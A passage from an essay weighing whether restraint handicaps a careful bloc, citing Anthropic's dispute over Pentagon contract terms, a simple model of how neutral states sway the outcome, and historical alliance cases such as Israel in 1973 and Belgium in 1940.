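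It is also hard to tell whether the Pentagon was punishing restraint. OpenAI kept its Pentagon work with contracts that ruled out similar uses. Anthropic may have been treated differently because of the contract wording, who decides whether a use is allowed, or politics. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reports that defence officials were furious about a public post by Amodei, which they thought he had written to impress his own staff and engineers elsewhere. The San Francisco judge found that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's speech, but the appeals court, working from the same facts, found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the exclusion.

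Anthropic's revenue doesn't isolate the effect of refusing the Pentagon's terms either. The company had a second setback in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new models and Anthropic took them offline (Fortune, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi) attributes the slowdown mainly to disappointing models. Nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown had it accepted the terms, so nobody can say how much revenue its refusal cost.

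Exclusion from military work could also matter beyond the lost revenue, because a company outside the Pentagon has less say in how the Pentagon uses AI. Yet Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that American forces used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after talks had collapsed. An actor with something others badly need can keep its scruples for longer, even if others object to them.

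### How allies and neutrals respond

Allies can matter more than any of these handicaps. Suppose a careful bloc and its rival each have 40% of the world's resources, neutral states have the other 20%, and restraint makes the careful side a tenth less effective. With a decisiveness of 3, its chance of winning depends heavily on what the neutrals do:

| Neutral states | Careful bloc's chance of winning |
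|---|---|
| All join the careful bloc | 71% |
| Stay out | 42% |
| All join the rival | 18% |

If the neutrals stayed out, the careful bloc would have a 50% chance of winning without a handicap. So it would be better off accepting the handicap if that persuaded the neutrals to join.

Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) gives some reason to think restraint might help a bloc in a conflict. He studied 36 alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states usually allied against the power that most threatened them rather than with it. They judged the threat by a power's aggressive intentions as well as its strength. A bloc that keeps promises and doesn't seize territory should therefore frighten fewer states into opposing it. But Walt thought weak states were more likely to side with a threatening power when they had no allies within reach. Neutrals might do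 the same if AI gave one bloc a sudden lead and the outcome already looked certain.

Hours before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, Prime Minister Golda Meir rejected a pre-emptive air strike because she feared Israel would lose American help if it struck first. Israel suffered heavy losses in the first days, and more than 2,500 of its soldiers died in the war. The United States then flew in large quantities of weapons, and Israeli forces were advancing when the fighting stopped. Meir's decision made sense because Israel could survive the first attack and had a powerful ally that cared who started the war.

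Restraint can also make an ally less useful. When President Obama considered promising in 2016 that the United States would never use nuclear weapons first, Japan and other allies reportedly objected because they relied on American weapons to deter attacks on themselves. Democracies also cannot count on help merely because they are democracies. Reiter and Stam found little evidence that democracies came to one another's aid in war.

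Belgium experienced both effects. Germany's invasion of neutral Belgium in 1914 helped bring Britain into the war, and the Allies later restored Belgian independence. In 1936 Belgium gave up its military alliance with France and returned to neutrality. To avoid provoking Germany, it would not let French and British troops take up positions on its soil in advance. They entered only after Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, and the Belgian army surrendered 18 days later.
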